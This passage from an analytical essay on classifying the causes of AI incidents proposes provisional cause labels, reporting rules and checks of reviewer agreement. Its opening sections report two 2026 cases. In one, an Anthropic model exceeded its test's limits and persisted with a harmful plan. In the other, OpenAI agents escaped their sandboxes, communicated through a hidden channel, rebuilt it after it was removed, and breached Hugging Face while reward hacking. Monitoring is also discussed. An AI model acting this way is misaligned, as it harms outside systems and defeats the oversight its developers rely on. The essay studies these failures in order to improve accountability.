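By 31 August the company was blaming two alignment issues as well as operational security: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can carry on, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It listed unanswered questions, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. In September Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about beliefs based on what a model said.

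Three experiments on Mythos 5 had changed its view. Researchers showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of it and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies classified 79 per cent as real. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1 per cent as real. So it could recognise the evidence but mostly did not during the task.

The researchers also reran the model from a point just before it committed to its most harmful plan, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which it said that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went outside the test's limits about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of runs. If a false belief had been the whole explanation, correcting it should have changed the model's conduct. The model abandoned its original route in every run only when an added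 line stated that the target was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those runs it still looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

Finally, they inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, the model stopped in 90 per cent of runs. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 40 per cent. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action because it has already begun it.

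Reruns also undermined one of July's more comforting findings. The newest of the three models had stopped its attack after identifying its target as a real company, and Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It might have stopped later in the other runs, but the single good outcome had been weak evidence of what the model would usually do.

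The count of incidents also changed, because the July search of about 141,000 test runs missed a set of records that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. Finding the four known cases again is a useful but small check on the search, and its designers already knew what those cases looked like.

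The origin of the biased reasoning is still undetermined. Anthropic found mild forms of it in about 2 to 3 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, but the rate did not rise during training, so training did not obviously reward it. The best lead comes from comparing two versions of the model that started from the same point in training. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the version trained on more tasks meant to teach appropriate limits averaged 2.8, and the released version averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left some of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made models lazy. It now calls the omission a mistake that probably contributed. But the version trained on more of these tasks still showed some bias, and scores from simulated tests cannot establish that the extra training would have prevented this incident.

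### How OpenAI explained the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's case was larger. In July 2026 many of its agents escaped their test environments, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were mostly trying to cheat on a security test. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI said that several models were involved and that it had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company called these "preliminary findings".

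Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also blamed missing safeguards and the company's own slow response to early warnings.

The evidence for persistence is fairly strong. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks, 22 per cent of the test's 898, that no OpenAI model had solved. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed on their message board. Agents stuck on hard problems also worked for longer, which gave them more time to find the board, so persistence is hard to separate from opportunity. Either way, part of the explanation is that the agents had an impossible task and no accepted way to give up.

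The security flaws explain how the agents got out, but not why so many of them kept trying. In early July, before anyone at OpenAI understood what the agents were doing, their activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed one known weakness and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. But by 8 July the agents had found other weaknesses and set up a new board.

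OpenAI is more tentative about training. During a run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent and the training rewarded them. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to what happened later. It also believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require training a comparison model without those rewards or that teamwork, and OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

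OpenAI did test the safeguards, and found that the system prompt and software that ordinary ChatGPT users have could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the security test more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, so the second result may overstate how well they work.

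Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the agreement with OpenAI limited the two groups to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not confirm its claims. A reader who learns of "an independent investigation" could easily assume it also covered the causes in training.

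Using the four levels of cause status, the evidence that the two companies published supports roughly the following entries.

| Stated cause | Published evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: internet connection left open | The error itself, and the models' use of the connection | Verified |
| Anthropic: biased reasoning and recklessness in Mythos 5 | Fresh copies judged the evidence differently; reruns with altered evidence | Probable |
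| Anthropic: too little training on appropriate limits | Two versions of the model compared in simulated tests | Suspected for the incident |
| Anthropic: where the biased reasoning came from | A search of training records without a clear result | Undetermined |
| OpenAI: security flaws in the test environment | Records of the agents using them | Verified |
| OpenAI: missing monitors and safeguards | Later tests with the safeguards in place | Probable |
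| OpenAI: tasks with no way to give up | Unsolved tasks dominated the agents' discussions | Probable |
| OpenAI: cheating and teamwork learned in training | Rising rates during training, with no comparison run | Suspected |

In both cases investigators found a real technical fault early, but it was only part of the explanation. Investigators can end an inquiry too soon by settling on "technical fault", just as they can by settling on "emergent behaviour".

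A first explanation also tends to spread more widely than its correction. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a computer-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the unauthorised access to misconfigured test environments. It is dated 1 September, a day after Anthropic added the two alignment issues. Anyone who counts causes from such entries will record these incidents as configuration errors, unless somebody amends the entries.

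### A provisional label

Both companies had full access to their own models and records, and still needed about five or six weeks to get from a first account to a much fuller one. Most investigators have less access and need something accurate to write in the meantime. The Army's NYDN is a useful starting point.

NYDN, "Not Yet Diagnosed (Nervous)", spared doctors near the front from guessing, and it came with a procedure for reaching a decision later. But the word "Nervous" already suggested a cause. A label such as "emergent, pending confirmation" would have the same flaw. "Cause undetermined, under review" is better because it doesn't suggest either explanation.

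The label also has to meet the 1922 committee's objection that such abbreviations become catchwords. Forms should spell the label out, and nobody should shorten it to "CUR". But that will not be enough, because "shell shock" was not an abbreviation and became the biggest catchword of all. People can repeat any short phrase without asking what it is based on. A better protection is to treat the label as incomplete without its details, so that nobody can file it as a bare phrase. For the clinic, a complete entry might read as follows.

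| Part of the label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Cause undetermined, under review |
| Failure | The assistant confirmed a scan after the calendar had rejected the request |
| Checked | Calendar code, system prompt and the past month's changes; no fault found. In a trial, the same checks found 14 of 20 planted faults |
| Not checked | Training data and reward signals, which only the developer can examine |
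| Suspected | Behaviour learned in training, because it recurs on other servers and is rare in the previous model |
| What would change this | A batch of mislabelled training examples, or the same failure in an unrelated model |
| Reviewer | A named investigator at the developer who did not work on the model, with the clinic's safety officer |
| Review date | Six weeks from the report |
| Until then | The software checks the calendar itself before it shows any confirmation |

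The reviewer should have access to evidence that the first writer lacked. In the clinic case, the reviewer should be someone at the developer, because the unanswered question is about training. The reviewer should not be someone whose own work may be at fault, and for a serious incident should be an outsider with access to the records. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and gives METR access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended.

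Six weeks is a judgement based on two cases, and both companies had put a great deal of effort into them. A simple fault might need only days, and an experiment that involves retraining a model might need months. What matters more is that the date is fixed when the writer applies the label, and that something has to happen when it arrives. The reviewer then has three choices:

- name a cause, with its status and the evidence for it;
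- renew the label, with a new date and a specific test to carry out before then;
- close the case as undetermined, and say which missing evidence prevented an answer.

If a date is missed, the label should be shown as overdue. It should never turn into "emergent behaviour" by default, because that would recreate the residual category the label was meant to avoid. Requiring a new test for each renewal prevents a company from extending the label indefinitely by changing the date. Earlier entries should stay on file with their dates, and whoever changes the label should notify everyone who received the old one, including the public databases.

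Developers might welcome such a label because "under review" sounds responsible, commits them to nothing and may outlast the public's interest. That is why the last line of the label matters. The clinic can stop patients from relying on the assistant's false confirmations without knowing why it gives them, so not knowing the cause is no excuse for leaving patients at risk. The Army also treated its NYDN men before it classified them.

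A company with thousands of minor failures a month cannot give each one a named investigator and a second look. It could reasonably close trivial cases as undetermined at once and reserve the full label for those that caused harm, nearly did, or keep recurring. It can reopen a closed case if a new tool or discovery makes the cause testable, as happened within months with the misaligned models of early 2025. Reopening a case requires the model and the exposure record, so the company has to keep both.

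## Writing the rule and checking that it works

A company that marks a case "cause undetermined, under review" still has to know whether to report it, whom to warn and how to count it in the meantime. A reporting rule can base the answers on the cause of the failure, proof of a fault, or the harm.

### Three candidate rules

Under a cause-first rule, the investigator works out which mechanism most probably produced the failure and files the case as a technical fault or as emergent behaviour. The best argument for this rule is that a report should help somebody prevent the next failure. Correcting a server setting may take an afternoon and retraining a model may take months, and different people do the two jobs. A developer who can look up every failure with the same mechanism may also discover that one bug caused a harmless oddity in one product and an injury in another.

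Under a proof-first rule, a case counts as a technical fault only if somebody has direct evidence, normally from removing the fault and putting it back. All other cases go into "no fault shown". The rule keeps engineers' hunches out of the statistics and stops a hospital from blaming its supplier just because an update went out the night before. Two reviewers with the same file should also usually agree, since they only check whether the evidence is there.

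Under a harm-first rule, the event and its harm determine whether a company must report and respond. The company records the cause in a separate field, with a cause status that it can revise. One reason for this rule is that people can learn of a harm long before they learn its cause. The hospital knows that a patient is ill on the day she arrives, but nobody may know for months why an AI assistant misled her. The rule also means that a company gains nothing by describing the cause more mildly and cannot escape the duty to report by losing its logs.

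### The same four incidents under each rule

In each of the following four invented incidents, a hospital's AI assistant tells a patient that her repeat prescription has gone through, when the pharmacy's computer has refused it. She goes without her medicine and spends a week in hospital. Because the harm is the same in all four, any difference in the results comes from the evidence about cause.

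- **Server bug:** A wrong server setting cut off the end of the pharmacy's messages, so the refusal never reached the assistant. When engineers corrected the setting on a copy of the system, the false confirmations stopped. When they restored it, the false confirmations came back.
- **Training effect:** The log shows that the assistant received the whole refusal. The previous version of the model rarely made this mistake, but nobody has tried the new version on other servers or examined its training data.
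- **Mixed case:** A faulty update replaced the pharmacy's plain refusal with an error number. In 1,000 replays, the assistant gives 100 false confirmations with the update and 40 without it. The update explains 60 per cent of the failures, and engineers suspect that the model learned in training to give the rest.
- **No logs:** The hospital's software deleted the logs on schedule before the patient complained, and the developer has withdrawn that version of the model. Only her screenshot remains.

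| Incident | Cause first | Proof first | Harm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server bug | Technical fault | Technical fault | Report it; fault verified |
| Training effect | Emergent behaviour | No fault shown | Report it; learned behaviour suspected |
| Mixed case | Technical fault, as the larger cause | Technical fault | Report it; fault verified for 60 per cent of failures, learned behaviour suspected for the rest |
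| No logs | The investigator's best guess | No fault shown | Report it; cause undetermined |

All three rules handle the server bug well. In the mixed case, the cause-first and proof-first rules both give a label that is true but incomplete. An engineer who read only "technical fault" might overlook the false confirmations that remain in 4 per cent of replays.

The rules differ most clearly on the incident without logs. Under the cause-first rule, the investigator has to guess the cause. The proof-first rule puts this incident, whose cause nobody could check, in the same class as the training effect, where the evidence points towards training. "No fault shown" is therefore a residual category, much like sickness under the 1922 committee's test for organic injury. The proof-first rule would also let a company keep its count of technical faults low by not testing for them.

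The cause-first rule works best for repair, provided that engineers can see how well the evidence supports the stated mechanism. The best rule for statistics depends on what someone wants to count. The proof-first rule gives a reliable minimum for the number of technical faults, which is two among the four cases here. The true number could be as high as four, because a defect in training might have caused the training effect and the case without logs could have any cause. The harm-first rule is better for counting injured patients.

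Liability also involves two separate questions. The first is whether the patient receives compensation. The harm-first rule suits this question because patients should not have to wait for an agreed mechanism, and the EU's product liability directive already spares claimants some of the burden of proving one. The second is who should pay. If the hospital and the developer dispute this, the proof-first standard is fairer, because a guess could cost one of them a great deal of money.

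The harm-first rule is best for public warnings, because patients in all four incidents needed the same advice, which was to check with the pharmacy.

One rule can serve all these purposes if the duty depends on the harm, the mechanism is recorded in a searchable field, and writers may use "verified" only when they have the evidence a proof-first rule would require.

### Paying for injuries nobody can explain

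American law already compensates some people for injuries of unexplained origin. In late 2016, US diplomats in Havana began to report vertigo, severe headaches and other symptoms, and officials elsewhere later reported similar illnesses. Some victims believed that a foreign power had attacked them with a directed-energy weapon, which harms people with energy such as pulses of radio waves.

Congress responded with the *Helping American Victims Afflicted by Neurological Attacks Act of 2021* (HAVANA Act), which lets agencies pay employees and their dependants for a "qualifying injury to the brain". The State Department's *Implementation of the HAVANA Act of 2021*, the regulation for its own staff, covers injuries connected with war, terrorism, hostile acts and "other incidents" that the Secretary of State designates. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines an "other incident"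 as new physical symptoms that "cannot otherwise be readily explained".

Applicants must show that they were injured, but not what injured them. A specialist must examine them in person. They can qualify if they have disabling neurological symptoms that began suddenly, were confirmed by a scan, physical examination or other suitable test, and needed at least 12 months of treatment. The standard payment is 75 per cent of a senior official's annual salary. People whose lives are more severely affected, such as those who need a full-time carer, can receive 100 per cent.

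"Other incident" is also a residual category. It probably does less damage than shell shock (S) did, because applicants also need positive medical evidence. But the word "readily" is vague, and someone with a real injury could lose a claim because a doctor found an ordinary explanation for it.

The official view of what causes Havana Syndrome has changed repeatedly. As Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*, a panel concluded in 2022 that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain some cases. Intelligence agencies judged a foreign campaign unlikely in 2023 and a foreign cause very unlikely in January 2025. In 2026 the director of national intelligence withdrew both assessments. If payment had depended on the prevailing theory, applicants' chances might have changed each time.

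In 2022 the U.S. Congress amended the Act to require yearly reports from the CIA for five years, each with an updated assessment of possible causes and any dissenting views within the intelligence agencies. An AI reporting rule could likewise set a fixed duty to respond and require separate, regular reviews of the cause.

Separating payment from cause did not make payment quick. In July 2026, nearly five years after the Act became law, the Pentagon announced that it had paid out nearly $3 million, in what it described as the first payments under any administration. It also renamed its "Anomalous Health Incidents" team the "Directed Energy Bio-Effects" team. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon disburses Havana Syndrome compensation, rebrands team focused on 'Directed Energy Bio-Effects'* (2026) notes that the new name suggests a heavy focus on directed-energy devices as a potential cause. A company would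 make a similar mistake if it renamed its list of undetermined cases "emergent behaviours".

### What air-accident investigators write

Air-accident investigators also act before they know the cause. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the timetable, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* summarises. The state in charge of an investigation normally sends a preliminary report within 30 days and publishes a final one within 12 months if possible. If it can't, it must issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. It must also recommend urgent safety measures at any stage, so an airline may have to inspect its aircraft long before anyone can explain the crash.

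ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) tells investigators to state a cause outright if they are certain of it, and to add a word such as "probable" or "likely" if they are reasonably sure. If the evidence is insufficient, they should have "no hesitation in stating that the causes remain undetermined". They may still give the most likely scenario with a suitable qualifier, but not a list of possible causes. ICAO doesn't explain the ban on lists, but one good reason for it is that each party could pick the cause that suited it.

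The manual also warns against assuming that a complicated question has only two possible answers. A form that offers only "technical fault" and "emergent behaviour" is based on that assumption.

ICAO prefers investigators to describe events rather than assign blame. For example, they should write that the aircraft crossed the start of the runway 16 knots too fast, not that the crew mismanaged its speed. A hospital could similarly write "the assistant confirmed a prescription that the pharmacy had refused" instead of "staff failed to supervise the assistant". But ICAO also says that investigators should not leave out a cause merely because readers might infer blame from it.

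Even experienced investigators often take more than a year to publish their findings. ICAO cites a review of 1,157 fatal accidents to larger aircraft between 1990 and 2016. Of the final reports that became public, 25 per cent appeared within a year, 65 per cent within two years and 94 per cent within four. These figures leave out accidents that never had a public report, so the full record is worse. A review six weeks after an AI incident is therefore a chance to look at the evidence again, and an answer may take much longer.

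Both precedents have an advantage that AI reporting usually lacks. The HAVANA Act pays claims from public funds, so no company has to defend itself against them. Official investigators examine air accidents, whereas an AI developer often investigates its own product. An AI rule therefore needs stronger protection against a company that would prefer not to find out why its product failed.

### The objection that harm-first rules blur learning

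Engineers can reasonably object that a harm-first rule does not help them, because it groups together the four prescription incidents, which need different repairs. Harm also depends partly on luck. A server bug might garble ten thousand restaurant recommendations without hurting anyone and then garble one prescription. If the company reports only the prescription, outsiders miss ten thousand earlier chances to notice the bug. Once a company has met its duty to report, it may also see little reason to pay for a long investigation.

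The first complaint can be answered because harm determines only who must report and respond. Engineers can still search the reports by mechanism and leave out causes that nobody has verified. The complaint about luck is harder to answer. A rule can require companies to report some dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, but it can't list every such event. Companies would also need a voluntary channel for near misses, and some would not use it. For unfinished investigations, a rule can require a named reviewer and a review date, but the reviewer can't force a company to run an expensive experiment.

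Harm can also be difficult to establish. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when that incident began or ended, or whether a database should record one incident or one for each family. A recommendation system that spreads false claims about an election may harm society without visibly harming any individual. A harm-first rule works best for deaths, injuries and losses that people can count. Regulators would have to define harms such as discrimination separately, and reviewers would probably disagree about them more often.

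### A short model rule

The following draft combines the three approaches. A regulator could adapt it, and so could a company that wanted a rule of its own.

1. A company must report an event within ten days of learning of it if its AI system plausibly contributed to a death, a hospital stay or serious damage to property. It must also report listed dangerous events that harmed nobody, such as monitoring that stopped while the log showed it running. Its view of the cause does not affect this duty. Any shorter legal deadline still applies.
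2. The company must save the exposure record at once. Its report must name the measure that now protects users, or explain why there is none.
3. The report must describe the event and the harm, and mark each exposure "yes", "no" or "not recorded". It must list the trigger, the mechanism and the contributing conditions separately, each with its own cause status and evidence.
4. A writer may enter "emergent behaviour" only with positive evidence that the model learned the behaviour in training. The entry must also state who searched for a defect and what they could examine.
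5. The incident team enters the first cause status. A named reviewer who did not build or run the suspected component then confirms or changes it. After a death, the reviewer must come from outside the company.
6. The reviewer must examine the case within six weeks. The reviewer may name a cause, renew "cause undetermined, under review" with a new date and a specific test, or close the case. If the reviewer misses the date, the label must show as overdue. If the case is still open after a year, the company must publish a progress statement on each anniversary.
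7. Anyone with relevant evidence may request a correction at any time, and the reviewer must reply in writing within 60 days. The company must keep the old entry with its date and send the new one to everyone who received the old one, including public databases.
8. A company may report similar events together if they involve the same system and the same kind of harm. It must not assume that they have the same cause.

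The four levels of cause status need definitions that two people can apply in the same way.

| Cause status | What the writer needs |
|---|---|
| Verified | Removing the cause stops the failure and restoring it brings the failure back, or a record directly shows the cause at work |
| Probable | Tests or comparisons favour this cause over the alternatives but leave a gap |
| Suspected | The cause fits the known facts, and the report names a test that could rule it out |
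| Undetermined | The evidence does not favour any cause |

ICAO's scale has no equivalent of "suspected", probably because the manual describes final reports. An AI company needs the word during an investigation to tell other engineers where to look. When the case closes, a suspected cause that is still untested should be relabeled "undetermined", and the earlier entry will still show the suspected cause.

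The ten-day limit matches the EU's deadline for reporting a death and, like the six weeks, is only a reasonable starting point. Because the rule says "plausibly", companies will report some events that had nothing to do with AI, since people who use a hospital's assistant are often ill already. These unnecessary reports are a drawback, but a company can correct one more easily than a regulator can discover a missing report.

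Requests for correction have no time limit, unlike appeals under the HAVANA Act. The State Department's *Amendments to HAVANA Act of 2021 Implementation Rules* (2026) gave applicants 60 days to appeal, so that they could not do so indefinitely. A deadline makes sense for a payment but less sense for a stated cause, because the decisive evidence may come from a tool that nobody has invented yet.

Clause 8 departs from a proposal by the AI Incident Database's editors, Paeth and colleagues, who group repeated events as "variants" if they share the same causes, similar harms and the same systems. That works when somebody knows the causes, but the four prescription incidents would look like variants to anyone who had only the patients' screenshots.

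### Checking whether two people apply the rule alike

Before adopting a rule, an organisation should test it on past incidents. In a hypothetical trial, two reviewers independently label the same 100 files, using a draft rule that allows only two labels.

| | Reviewer B: fault | Reviewer B: emergent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: fault | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Reviewer A: emergent | 15 | 30 | 45 |
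| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 70 of the 100 incidents. Some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled the incidents at random. Each reviewer labels 55 per cent of the incidents "fault", so by chance they would both choose it in 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25 per cent of cases. They would both choose "emergent" in 0.45 × 0.45, or 20.25 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 50.5 per cent.

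Cohen's kappa measures how much better the reviewers did than chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers achieved about two fifths of the possible improvement on chance. With only 100 files, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.21 to 0.58.

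A score of 0.39 is too low for a label that affects who pays or who must report. But the problem would not appear in published totals. Both reviewers would put technical faults at 55 per cent of incidents, and a reader might take the matching figures as confirmation, even though the reviewers had disagreed about 30 of the incidents.

Kappa can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose the reviewers had agreed on "fault" 68 times and on "emergent" twice, with 15 disagreements each way as before. They would still agree on 70 per cent of incidents, but chance alone would produce about 72 per cent agreement, so kappa would be −0.06. An organisation should publish the whole table along with the score.

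The next step is to read the 30 disputed files. If most of them lack the decisive log, a clearer definition of "fault" won't help, and the reviewers need to be able to answer "undetermined". If the logs are complete and the reviewers interpreted them differently, the definition needs revising. The organisation should test the revised rule on new files, because the reviewers will remember the old ones. Once it adopts all four levels of cause status, it can use weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between "verified" and "probable" as smaller than one between "verified" and "undetermined".

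Reviewers can also agree with each other and be wrong. If a rule told Army doctors to write S whenever the form was blank, they could agree perfectly about the blank forms and still be wrong about many of the men. An organisation can test for this by giving reviewers some incidents it has staged with planted faults. It should remove the decisive log from some of these files before the reviewers see them. The correct label for those files is "undetermined", and reviewers who confidently name a cause are guessing, even if they are right.

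### What researchers know about real consistency

There is little published evidence on how consistently people label the causes of AI incidents. Paeth and colleagues draw on more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database and two sets of categories that annotators applied to some of them. The designers of one set, which covers types of harm, repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures. This reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it, partly because they had different cultural and personal experiences. The paper reports no kappa or other measure of agreement.

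Paeth and colleagues also doubt that more access would always establish the cause. Deciding whether an AI system caused a harm means judging what would have happened without the system, which may be impossible to know. Even a developer's logs may be incomplete, so the editors recommend recording the uncertainty, as the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy does.

Automation makes it possible to label far more incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to classify every incident in the database. Spot-checks suggested that for about 20 per cent of incidents, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points, and a few differed by much more. Disagreements were more common in categories that depended on how a report described the harm than in those that depended on numbers. This supports basing a reporting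 duty on deaths and hospital stays instead of a general judgement that harm was "serious".

The 20 per cent figure concerns severity. The tool also recorded whether a human or an AI caused the risk and whether the outcome was intentional, but Mylius gives no error rate for those labels. They may well be less reliable, since news reports describe injuries more often than mechanisms. It is worth copying the tool's practice of storing a short reason for each label, which let people trace mistakes. It is also worth copying how the tool rated severity from a structured summary, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors.

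The largest of these studies, *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to find what companies and authorities had done in response. The model found such actions in 6,893 articles and assigned each of those articles up to five of 32 labels, such as "testing and auditing" or "denial and defensive-based actions", for a total of 23,994 labels.

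When the researchers reworded their instructions to the model, each category's share of the labels changed by only 1 to 3 per cent, which they call a reasonable degree of stability. But the shares can stay the same even when individual articles get different labels, just as the two invented reviewers both reported 55 per cent despite their disagreements. The researchers also checked 300 articles by hand and counted a label as accurate if they agreed with one another that it fitted. They could see the label the model had assigned, and people tend to accept a label they are shown more readily than they would choose it themselves. The study reports no kappa.

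Popchanovska and colleagues may be right that AI failures "rarely arise from isolated technical defects", but counting the responses to those failures cannot establish it. A company might withdraw a chatbot because of a server bug, a habit learned in training or bad publicity, and the withdrawal would get the same label in each case.

### Signs that a rule is failing

A rule that passed its trial can still work less well over time, so somebody should check the labels every few months. One sign of trouble is a growing residual category, such as a rise in "undetermined" from 20 to 45 per cent of reports in a year. If "not recorded" has also become more common in the exposure fields, companies are keeping worse records. If the records are as good as before, investigators may have stopped looking for causes, or the incidents may have become harder to explain. If "undetermined" suddenly almost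 disappears but the logs have not improved, writers have probably gone back to guessing. The checker should also read a sample of "emergent behaviour" entries and count how many cite positive evidence.

Reviewers may also begin to choose labels based on their consequences. If a regulator exempts incidents due to user error and the share of reports blaming users doubles the next month, the exemption is probably part of the reason. An organisation can test for this by giving two groups of reviewers the same files, telling one group that "technical fault" will lead to a fine and telling the other nothing about consequences. If the first group uses the label less often, the prospect of a fine is influencing its judgement. The Army never ran such a test, so nobody can say how far the value of a wound stripe, or the need to keep men at the front, affected what doctors wrote.

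The easiest problem to detect is a provisional label that nobody reviews. A regulator can publish how many labels are overdue for review, how old they are and how many times each company has renewed them. An old case may still be under active investigation, since many air-accident investigations last for years. But if a company has renewed a label three times and run none of the tests it promised, the regulator should send its own investigator while the model and the logs still exist.
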